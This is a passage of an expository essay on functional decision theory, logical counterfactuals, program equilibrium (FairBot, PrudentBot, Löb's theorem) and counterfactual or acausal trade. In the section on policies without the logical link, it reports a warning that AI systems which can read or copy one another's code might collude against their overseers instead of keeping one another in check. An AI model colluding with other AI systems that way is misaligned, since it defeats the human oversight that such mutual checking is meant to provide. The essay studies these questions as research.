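Drescher had also left open which links between two people's choices should count. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed an answer in 2017, using the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, and their designs may differ, but both will display 7336 if they work properly. Anyone who sees one display can therefore be fairly sure what the other shows.

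Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. The systems need not have a common origin. If explorers found two calculators doing the same sum on different sides of the universe, they might conclude that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. Two species might likewise arrive independently at the same theory of rational choice.

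Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays would write something different if the display were different. Mere correlation does not qualify. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink even if the scribe had bought a green one. By this test, the acts of two people from the same town who tend to act alike are merely correlated, unless the same reasoning produces both.

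Newcomb's predictor passes the test because she has an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, so in effect the agent has a twin inside the predictor's mind. The lesion in the smoking problem fails the test because it does not model the agent's reasoning. An FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking problem.

To compare her options, such an agent imagines her decision function giving different outputs. For each output, she changes everything that subjunctively depends on it and holds everything else fixed. This requires her to imagine something impossible, because a function that returns "cooperate" for a given input does so by logical necessity. It could no more have returned "defect" than 6288 + 1048 could have had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from impossible suppositions,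 and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician working on an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, while an FDT agent may be almost certain what she will choose and must still ask what would have followed if her function had returned something else. Asking "what if I used a different decision function?" would not avoid the problem, because she would still have to imagine predictors and twins responding as though her actual function had behaved differently.

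### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares state both theories in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | one of the acts open to the agent |
| argmax over a | the act for which the quantity that follows is greatest |
| E(V \| …) | the expected value of V under the condition after the bar |
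| V | the value of the outcome to the agent |
| P | her beliefs, in the form of probabilities |
| G | a graph whose arrows show what depends on what |
| x | what she has observed |
| ACT | the physical act she performs |
| OBS | her observation |
| do(… = a) | set this variable to a, update everything that depends on it according to G, and leave the rest alone |

The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears twice in the second formula. On the left it is the act the agent arrives at, while on the right it is a variable in her model of the world that stands for the output of her decision function before she knows it. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the symbols inside the second expression to distinguish it from the first, and cite a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene to show that such self-reference is harmless.

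In the CDT formula, the agent imagines changing her physical act, so only the effects of that act change with it. In the FDT formula, she imagines changing the output of her decision function, so the behaviour of anyone else who computes or predicts that function changes too. Under FDT, G must therefore include logical and mathematical connections as well as causal ones.

CDT and FDT also differ in how the agent uses what she has seen. Under CDT she revises her beliefs to fit her observation, which the formula represents with the term OBS = x. The FDT formula omits that term and uses x only to select which output of her function to vary. If she has seen a full box, for example, she varies what her function returns for a full box. FDT follows Dai's first theory in this respect.

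In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version closer to Dai's revision. In that version, the agent chooses a complete policy and then applies it to what she has observed. They use the simpler formula because the two versions agree in all the dilemmas they discuss. They say the difference matters in certain dilemmas with more than one agent. One example is Dai's case of two copies who must act differently on different observations.

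### Twins and weaker links

In the twin dilemma, neither player observes anything before choosing, so x drops out of the formulas. A CDT agent's graph has no arrow from her act to her twin's, so she treats her twin's choice as fixed and defects. An FDT agent's graph has arrows from her decision function to both acts. Setting its output to "cooperate" brings her $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" brings her $1,000, so she cooperates.

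Few people have an exact twin, but the formula can also accommodate doubt about the link. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability s that the other player is computing her function. Otherwise the other player will cooperate with some probability p that has nothing to do with her. Her two options are then worth:

- Cooperating: s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × p × $1,000,000
- Defecting: $1,000 + (1 − s) × p × $1,000,000

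The difference is s × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so she should cooperate if s is greater than 0.001. The threshold is low because cooperating costs little compared with what mutual cooperation brings. In Hofstadter's letter, the payoffs are $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection and $5 for defecting alone. With those payoffs, s must exceed 1/3 if an unconnected player is sure to defect, and 1/2 if he is sure to cooperate.

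This calculation treats the link as either wholly present or wholly absent, which is reasonable if the agent is unsure whether the other player is an exact copy. It is harder to say what s means for two people who share only some habits of thought, and the formula does not help, because the agent has to supply G herself.

A follower of EDT also cooperates with her twin, so this case doesn't show what FDT adds to that theory. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking lesion is a poor test as well. It requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires, and they recommend that philosophers stop using it. They prefer a case they call XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter if and only if either the house has no termites and she will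 pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay.

When the letter arrives, a follower of EDT pays, because given that she has received it, paying is conclusive evidence that her house is sound. But her policy has no effect on the termites. If the chance of an infestation is t, someone who would pay loses t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 on average, and someone who would refuse loses only t × $1,000,000. A follower of FDT refuses, because the letter's arrival depends on her decision function and the termites don't. She likewise treats her twin's choice as varying with her own because both depend on that function, and correlation alone would not be enough.

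### Transparent boxes

Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem is a harder test. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1 million in box B if and only if she expects the agent, on seeing it there, to leave the $1,000 in box A. The agent sees the million.

Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes because they see that this brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. An FDT agent considers the consequences of each output her decision function could give when box B is full. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she found box B empty.

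If her function returns "take one box", there is a 0.99 chance that the predictor foresees this and the agent gets $1,000,000. There is a 0.01 chance that the predictor errs and she finds box B empty, in which case she gets $1,000 with probability q. Her expected payoff is $990,000 + $10q. If her function returns "take both", there is a 0.01 chance that the predictor fills box B by mistake and she gets $1,001,000. There is a 0.99 chance that she finds it empty and gets $1,000 with probability q. Her expected payoff is then $10,010 + $990q, although the $10,010 is misprinted in the paper. She would take both boxes if B were empty, so q is 1. She therefore takes one box, because its expected payoff is $990,010, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

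The predictor's rule refers to what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If the predictor instead forecast only whether she would take one box, she could adopt the policy of taking one box only if box B is empty, and then no prediction about her would come true. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) describe this problem in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* and avoid it by having predictions depend on the agent's policy and not directly on her act.

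Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving the $1,000 is equivalent to paying the driver in Parfit's desert. In both cases someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent, having received it, will give up $1,000. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this is because the money in the box is more vivid than the danger in the desert, or because people feel it would be wrong to betray someone who has saved their life. If the second explanation is right, people who approve of paying may be responding to a debt of gratitude, which plays no part in the FDT calculation, so their approval is weak evidence for FDT.

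They also appeal to the value of information. A follower of EDT who expects to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because if she could not see into box B, she would take only that box, and the predictor would fill it. It is odd for a rational agent to pay to avoid information, and an FDT agent never has to do so.

On the other side, an agent who can already see the million has nothing left to secure. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that under FDT it is irrelevant that she can see the money, and her choice depends instead on what would be in the box under different assumptions about what FDT recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who act on the thought that they have nothing left to secure usually find the box empty, which is true, but this agent's box is full. She gives up only $1,000 by following FDT here, whereas in the later Bomb case an agent who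 follows it dies.

### Blackmail and voting

The reasoning that makes an FDT agent cooperate reliably also makes her refuse to pay blackmailers. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would do $1,000,000 of damage both to herself and to the agent if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent then learns by letter that the program is running.

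Followers of CDT and EDT pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she blackmails them. An FDT agent compares the policies of paying and refusing. An agent who would pay is blackmailed and loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse is blackmailed only when the blackmailer mistakenly predicts that the agent would pay. If the probability of that mistake is e, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so it is the better policy as long as e is below 0.1%.

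Yudkowsky and Soares consider an error rate of 0.09%, at which a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, and the agent refuses. They then say that the agent would pay at a rate of 0.011%. This appears to be a slip for 0.11%, because refusing would cost $1,100 on average at 0.11% but only $110 at 0.011%.

If the rate is 0.09% and the letter arrives, the agent knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. She still refuses, to carry out a policy that has failed on this occasion, and she and the blackmailer each lose $1,000,000. Kavka's objection to retaliating after deterrence has failed applies fully here. The argument also assumes that the blackmailer adapts to the agent's policy. A blackmailer might instead adopt a policy of starting the program whatever she predicts, hoping that victims will adapt to her. A commenter on Nesov's post raised a similar problem about two agents who each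 try to commit to ignoring the other's commitments, and admitted to having no solution.

In the last case, an agent can spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and she will receive $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. Suppose all ten follow CDT and know this about one another. Yudkowsky and Soares say that none of them will vote unless they are already convinced that the others will. If each of the other nine has an independent chance v of voting, a follower of CDT votes only if v⁹ × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which requires v to be above about 46%, and she cannot raise v by her own reasoning.

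Ten FDT agents recognise that, because they share the same reasoning, they will either all vote or all stay at home. If they all vote, each ends up $999,000 better off, and if they all stay at home, none of them gains anything. So each agent votes, "not out of altruism" but because she is aware that the others will reason as she does. Like Wolf's game with the buttons, this is not a prisoner's dilemma, since nobody gains by staying at home when the others vote. The FDT agents need only know that they are all solving the same problem in the same way, whereas the players in Wolf's game needed to trust one another.

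Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to one person at different times. Someone values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping today's gym visit at $1,000. A single visit makes no difference to her fitness, so if she follows CDT, she always skips it. If she follows FDT, she reasons that next week's decision will be like this week's, and she goes. She cooperates with her future self for the same reason that she votes with nine other people, and the reason is equally strong in both cases, even though most people care about their own future in a way that they don't care about fellow voters.

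### Policies without the logical link

FDT combines two ideas that a person could accept separately. One is to choose policies without first updating on one's observations, and the other is to treat the choices of everyone who computes the same function as varying together. MacDermott and colleagues separated these ideas by adding a variable for the agent's policy to Pearl's graphs, alongside the usual variable for her act. They then worked out what an agent would do under six theories. In their terms, an agent following an "updateful" theory revises her beliefs based on her observations before she chooses.

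| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Someone who follows updateless CDT chooses the policy with the best causal effects. She takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because in the graphs the prediction is an effect of her policy. A predictor who has studied her disposition would have made a different prediction if that disposition had been different. She would pay Nesov's Omega for the same reason.

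But she defects against her twin. In this version of the dilemma, both players run identical source code, which is a common cause of their policies. If someone physically altered the agent's compiled copy of the code, the twin would act as before. So her policy has no effect on her twin's, and a policy of defecting is worth $1,000 more than one of cooperating, just as the act was. Ignoring her observations doesn't help either, since neither player has any.

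To cooperate, she has to imagine the shared code compiling differently everywhere it runs, not just in her own copy. MacDermott and colleagues call this a logical intervention, as opposed to a physical one. Once she reasons this way, her twin's choice follows from hers.

A person persuaded by the cases of the hitchhiker and Nesov's coin may therefore still see no reason to cooperate with her twin. Like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, she has reason to be dependable only towards people who can tell what she is like. Cooperation based on likeness alone needs the logical link. Others don't always welcome such cooperation. MacDermott and colleagues warn that AI systems, whose code is easy to copy or inspect, might collude against their overseers when they are meant to keep one another in check.

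To act on the logical link, an agent has to know where it holds. A follower of CDT can in principle learn what she needs by experiment: she finds agents like herself in the same situation, assigns them acts at random and records the results. A follower of EDT only needs to observe what such agents do and how they fare. MacDermott and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody could yet say how an FDT agent would learn what she needs to know, "even in principle". An experimenter can't make a piece of code compile differently everywhere to see which other agents change. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares had called the question of how an FDT agent could learn this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

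MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. An agent who follows it chooses the policy she would be most pleased to learn she had, judged without regard to her observations. She pays the driver, leaves the $1,000 and cooperates with her twin, and she can learn the relevant correlations by observation. The theory seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. But she would cooperate because her policy is evidence of her twin's, and causal theorists do not accept that as a reason to act.

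## Cooperating with those who would have cooperated, 2014 to 2015

Two of Gauthier's constrained maximisers can defect against each other, because each cooperates only if she expects the other to. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proved that two computer programs with much the same rule will cooperate if each can read the other's code. *Counterfactual trade* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015), posted on LessWrong under the name owencb, suggested that we can have reason to help people who may never be able to return the favour, if they would have helped us had our positions been reversed.

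### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who submit computer programs to play for them. Each program can read the others' code before it produces a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own program.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does.

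Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The two copies cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and she gets at most 1, so neither has reason to switch. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot, and credit earlier versions to J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee. A player who follows CDT would also submit it if she expected the other player to, because the other program reads hers and responds to it. Choosing directly between cooperating and defecting would not have this causal effect on the other player's move.

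Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome of the original game in which each player gets at least as much as she could secure if the others tried to minimize her payoff. In Critch's game that minimum is 1, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are some unequal outcomes. For example, the programs could have one player always cooperate and the other cooperate 60% of the time, which gives them 1.2 and 2.4 on average. The player who gets 1.2 has no reason to switch, because any other program would leave her with at most 1.

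CliqueBot is also fragile. If one programmer adds a comment to her copy, the two programs defect against each other even though they would otherwise behave identically. Barasz and colleagues compared a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". They wanted a program that responds to its opponent's behavior, however the opponent is written. A program could try to predict that behavior by running its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, each run starts another and neither program ever decides.

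### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues' program, FairBot, instead looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so they can translate a statement about what a program will do into a statement of arithmetic. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it.

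When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent with this rule. The two programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them, like Critch himself, at first wrongly thought that both proof searches would fail because neither program would make the first move.

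The proof depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ stand for the sentence "there is a proof of φ in PA". According to Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if □φ, then φ", then PA proves φ.

This is surprising because "if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true" seems harmless to believe about any sentence φ. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If PA proved "if there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove the hypothesis, which is false. A sound system can therefore prove "if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ.

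Now let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The proof that both are true runs as follows:

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second will, so if □B, then A. In the same way, if □A, then B. Both facts follow from the programs' code, so PA can prove them.
2. Therefore, if □A and □B, then A and B.
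3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part. Therefore, if □(A and B), then A and B.
4. Step 3 has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires, and PA can prove it. So PA proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if □ψ, then φ". Suppose there is a proof of ψ. Then there is a proof of "if □ψ, then φ". There is also a proof of □ψ, because PA can verify any proof that exists. Together, these give a proof of φ. So PA can prove "if □ψ, then □φ". If PA can also prove "if □φ, then φ", it can prove "if □ψ, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. Since PA can prove ψ, it can also prove □ψ, and φ follows. The argument has a fixed number of steps and doesn't require an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

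This result answers the worry about Gauthier's constrained maximisers, at least for players who decide by searching for proofs. It also shows that two players can cooperate without being copies of each other. Their programs can be written in different languages and search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as those systems have enough in common. Hofstadter claimed that knowing one another to be similarly able is enough for players to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues considered this controversial and assumed instead that each player has some ability to predict the other.

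### Limited searches and simulations

A program that searches every possible proof may never stop. Critch therefore limited FairBot to proofs of at most k characters and proved that two copies still cooperate if k is large enough. The same is true of any two suitable programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how large k has to be as an open problem, so the result does not yet show that the search is feasible for real programs.

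*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a proof system in full and uses the proof-checking software Lean to verify what such programs do. It also settles what happens when FairBot with a limited search, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, plays against a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that FairBot defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into a proof of the same length, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that its opponent cooperates when the opponent in fact defects, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and its opponent cooperates.

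Two FairBots with long enough searches cooperate, so by the same symmetry, two of the more trusting programs must defect against each other. These programs, which give their opponents the benefit of the doubt, are also exploited by FairBot.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that avoids proofs. It cooperates with some small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's code to see what the opponent does against it, then does the same. When two such programs meet, each run may start another, but every run has a chance ε of ending the chain. If ε is 0.05, the chain ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the program it ran, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld likened the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's previous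 move.

However, the program also cooperates 5% of the time with a program that always defects. With Critch's payoffs, the defector gets 1.1 on average, but it would get 2 by cooperating. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider such programs more practical than FairBot, because it may be difficult or impossible to prove what an opaque program such as a large neural network will do.

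### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot was too generous. It defects against DefectBot, which always defects, because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. But it cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting, at no risk.

PrudentBot, designed to collect the extra payoff, cooperates only if it finds both a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. It looks for the second proof in a stronger system, PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because FairBot does so only when there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if PA could prove that any proof is missing, it could also prove its own consistency. Gödel showed that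 PA cannot do this if it is consistent.

With Critch's payoffs, the program named in each row gets the following against the program named at the top:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

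PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program here except when the opponent is CliqueBot. No program can do best against all opponents, though, because for any given program, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

Barasz and colleagues defended exploiting an opponent that cooperates unconditionally, though this may seem wrong. They gave the example of a person with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could in principle mutate and make her much sicker, which might cause a larger outbreak, but she knows that it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, but nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by infecting her friends.

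The example works because nobody cares about a virus. Barasz and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the case would be different if people cared about viruses as they do about healthy friends, or if viruses could predict their hosts' behaviour and mutate accordingly, and that both considerations apply far more to human beings. If the unconditional cooperator is a person, PrudentBot's rule amounts to taking advantage of her because she is kind to everyone. A player who valued her for her own sake would have a reason not to, which the proofs do not provide.

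PrudentBot cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot by how they treat it, because PA can prove that both would cooperate with it. It therefore has to check how they would treat DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues showed that no program of this general type can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it examines only how its opponent will treat it. To tell whether someone's cooperation is conditional, one has to consider what she would do in a situation she is not in.

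### Similarity, prediction and reciprocity

Barasz and colleagues warned that their results have no direct implications for people, whose ability to read one another only slightly resembles a program's ability to read code. But people do make predictions about each other, and someone who meets a stranger only once may have several reasons to cooperate.

One player may cooperate because she cares about the other. Otherwise she has to think that his choice would vary with hers. It might vary because the two are similar, as with twins, or because he reciprocates, predicting what she will do and cooperating only if he expects her to cooperate.

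Reciprocity requires that his prediction depend on what she will do, and that his act depend on his prediction. Suppose he predicts correctly 80% of the time, so the chance that he expects her to cooperate is 80% if she will and 20% if she won't. Suppose he also cooperates with 90% of the people he expects to cooperate and with 10% of the rest. Her cooperating then raises the chance that he cooperates by (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.48. With Critch's payoffs, she would give up 1 for an expected return of 0.96, so reciprocity alone is not quite enough reason for her to cooperate.

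A little similarity would make up the difference. If it raised the chance of his cooperating by another 0.05, her expected return would be 1.06. A little concern for him would also be enough. If she valued each unit of his payoff at 3% of a unit of her own, cooperating would be worth it even after counting what his cooperation costs him. People may therefore cooperate for a combination of reasons, none of which would be sufficient alone.

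The figure of 80% is easy to overestimate. A friend who has known her for years may predict her choices very well from her past conduct. But if she decided to defect this time, he would still expect her to cooperate, because his evidence would be the same. When she judges her present act, she can count only the part of his prediction that would have been different if she had chosen differently. She can count more when judging a whole policy, since a policy of defecting would also have shown in how she treated people before.

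### Counterfactual trade

Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot interact, each acting on a prediction of the other. Cotton-Barratt thought it must be rare, because it is generally very hard to predict that some distant agent exists and what it will do. He suggested that people can find partners more easily by imagining a salient alternative to their own situation.

Suppose that Ann has a car and Ben is stranded, and call this situation X. Ann can easily imagine situation Y, in which she is the one stranded and Ben has the car. Cotton-Barratt calls the two people in X A and B, and their counterparts in Y A′ and B′:

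| | Able to help | In need |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation X** | A (Ann) | B (Ben) |
| **Situation Y** | B′ (Ben's counterpart) | A′ (Ann's counterpart) |

The trade is between A and B′, the two people with cars. A helps B, and B′ helps A′. The stranded people give nothing, so B's inability to repay A does not matter. Cotton-Barratt's conditions for the trade include that each person is very similar to their counterpart, and that X is as salient from B′'s point of view as Y is from A's. A must also care about A′, and B′ must care about B. Otherwise A would be helping B in return for a benefit to someone she does not care about.

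Drescher's Ann could also have reason to help someone who would never repay her, but all three people in his example existed. Nesov's counterfactual mugging, like this trade, involves a situation that did not occur, but Omega pays out according to a fixed rule, whereas B′ has to decide whether to help, as A does.

Cotton-Barratt offered two motives for taking part. One is that the counterparts may be real. If there is a large multiverse, it contains many people very like Ann in many situations, and she may care what happens to them. The other motive is practical. An agent who cannot work out what would be ideal may do better by acting as if she were trading with an imagined counterpart than by following any other rule as simple to apply.

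He thought some familiar morality could be interpreted this way. If people traded with the situation in which their positions were reversed, they would treat others as they would like to be treated, which is the golden rule. He suggested that this could be why people accept the rule, but did not claim that it is.

Cotton-Barratt gave a similar explanation of why people feel less obligation to those outside their own community. It is easier to imagine changing places with a neighbour than with someone from a distant society, and in the reversed situation the neighbour would find it easier too. A person can therefore be more confident that a neighbour would have helped her, and has more selfish reason to help him. Cotton-Barratt expected concern for others to change when social changes lead people to imagine changing places with different people. He thought this could lead to something like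 a test, but had not worked one out. Without such a test the explanation has little support, because people also have more sympathy for their neighbours and more chance of meeting them again, and either fact would explain the pattern.

More speculatively, he suggested that people who traded with a very large set of counterparts might all come to serve some weighted average of everyone's interests. Those with more power to affect the world would count for more, and those who could not or would not trade would count only as far as the traders cared about them.

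### Who can expect to gain

A simple model shows why power matters. Suppose that two people will meet, and that one of them will be strong enough to help the other. With probability r I will be the strong one. Helping costs the helper c and is worth b to the person who receives it. Let m be the amount by which my being a helper raises the chance that the other person would help me. Before I know my position, a policy of helping has an expected value of

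(1 − r) × m × b − r × c.

So helping pays in advance if (1 − r)mb is greater than rc. With b = 50, c = 10 and m = 0.6, the results are:

| Chance that I am the strong party | Expected return | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 | +10 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 9.5 | −8 |

Each act of helping gives the recipient 40 more than the helper loses, however likely I am to be strong. But if I am strong 95% of the time, a policy of helping makes me worse off, because I am rarely the one in need.

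We might still agree on unequal terms. Suppose that when I am strong I give only a tenth of the help, at a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, while the other person would give me the full amount. I then expect to pay 0.95 and receive 1.5. If m is also 0.6 for him, he expects to pay 0.5 and receive 2.85. We both gain, but my needs count for more than his because I am usually the stronger one. If I instead valued his good for its own sake, at more than a fifth of the weight I give my own, I would help him in full, no matter how unlikely I was to need help myself.

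The quantity m also depends on the other person's reasons. It is zero if he would never help me. It is also zero if he would help me whatever I was like, so his kindness gives me no reason of this sort to help him. PrudentBot likewise defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone.

Once I learn that I am the strong party, r becomes 1. If I help now, I lose 10 and can gain nothing. If my counterparts are imaginary, then, as in counterfactual mugging, a self-interested follower of CDT or EDT refuses to help, while an updateless agent still helps if the policy looked good in advance. But the updateless agent has to decide how far back "in advance" goes. For someone born rich, r may be near one half if she treats being born rich as one of her observations, but if she takes it as given, r is close to 1 and the policy was never worth adopting.

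If the counterparts were real, r would be the proportion of cases in which someone like me is strong, and the others would still exist after I learned my own position. I could then have reason to help without ignoring anything I know, because people like me in the other cases would actually receive help. But I would need to care about them, since someone who cares only about what happens to herself gains nothing when her counterpart is rescued.

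### Objections

A reader called gjm asked what reversed positions could mean for a white slaveowner in the United States in the early nineteenth century. Society was so slanted against the man he owned that, in any plausible world like theirs, the two could have exchanged roles only if both were also utterly different people.

Cotton-Barratt agreed that the reversal was underspecified, like many alternatives people imagine. He said that when a reversal is hard to construct, it is less salient, so people are less confident that they have a partner and need the benefit to be larger relative to what they give up. He added that the owner could trade with a world in which the other man has a different kind of power over him, so the roles don't have to be exactly reversed.

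The first reply is consistent, but it concedes a lot. If the owner has a 95% chance of being the stronger man and m falls to 0.1, he should help only when the benefit is more than 190 times the cost. Counterfactual trade would then give the least protection to the people whose subjection is most secure. The reply about other kinds of power leaves too much choice about which imagined world to consider. The enslaved man could have power over his owner in many different worlds, and he would treat the owner well in some and take revenge in others. The owner also needs a reason to care about the person who would be in his place, and that reason is weaker the more the reversal makes that person different from him.

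Another reader, Lumifer, objected that a counterfactual person does not exist, and that nobody can trade with a figment of her own imagination. A commenter called evand answered that the reasoning amounts to "I know they would have done the same for me", which people often say about a friend who will never be able to repay a favour. Lumifer replied that the friend is real and that helping him without hope of repayment is altruism. A third reader, Bobertron, argued that the return comes later, because if I am ever in trouble, my friend will probably resemble the helpful friend I imagined and will really help me. That is a good reason to help a friend, but it concerns help I may one day need from a real person, so it fails when he could never be in a position to give it.

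Cotton-Barratt's reply to Lumifer drew on both of his motives. If there is a multiverse, the partner is a real person elsewhere, and Ann's ability to imagine him is some evidence that he exists. On the practical interpretation, Ann acts as though she were trading with an imagined partner because this is a manageable way to trade with other real people who do the same. Both answers require the benefits to come from someone real, so Cotton-Barratt had in effect accepted Lumifer's premise.

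The commenter kokotajlod doubted that people could enforce such a deal, and he thought all trade depends on enforcement. Two AI systems might simulate each other and see that each had altered itself to keep the agreement, but he did not think humans could do this. Cotton-Barratt did not reply to him in the discussion.

LessWrong's article *Acausal trade* accepts that the parties cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. It bases the trade instead on each party knowing that the other can somehow predict it. FairBot shows that prediction can replace punishment, but only if the prediction is good enough to catch a change in behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other program sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises over programs are those of the ordinary game.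 In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

If Ann drives past Ben, B′ can't observe it from the situation where her counterpart is stranded. A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* was most sceptical of trades that are acausal "in both directions" for a similar reason. In an example discussed there, a later civilisation will check whether someone has left an apple for it, so that person can reason in the ordinary way about the effects of her act. Ann can't do this, and has to rely on B′ reasoning as she does, so that if she decides to drive past, he does too. Counterfactual trade therefore depends more on similarity than on detection, and people who think very differently have little reason to take part.

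Kokotajlod also pointed out that the multiverse version is a straightforward case of acausal trade, since the partner exists in another universe. Lumifer had made much the same point about branches of the universe. Cotton-Barratt had told Lumifer that it is very hard to judge how common different worlds are, and whether people in them would think of ours. Salient alternatives pick out a set of worlds that both partners can easily reason about. On this account, the imagined reversal is a way of finding partners for acausal trade, and whether to trade with them depends on whether trade across a large universe makes sense.

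That leaves the practical motive, which kokotajlod asked Cotton-Barratt to explain further. Suppose that many real people follow a rule of helping anyone who would have helped them if their positions were reversed. Each of them will sometimes be strong and sometimes in need, and when in need will get help from others who follow the rule. The model still applies, with r as the share of a person's encounters in which she is the strong one. If others help her because they have seen how she behaves, her motive is ordinary concern for her reputation. If they cannot see how she behaves, she has a practical reason to follow the rule only if she thinks that they adopt or reject it for the same reasons she does.

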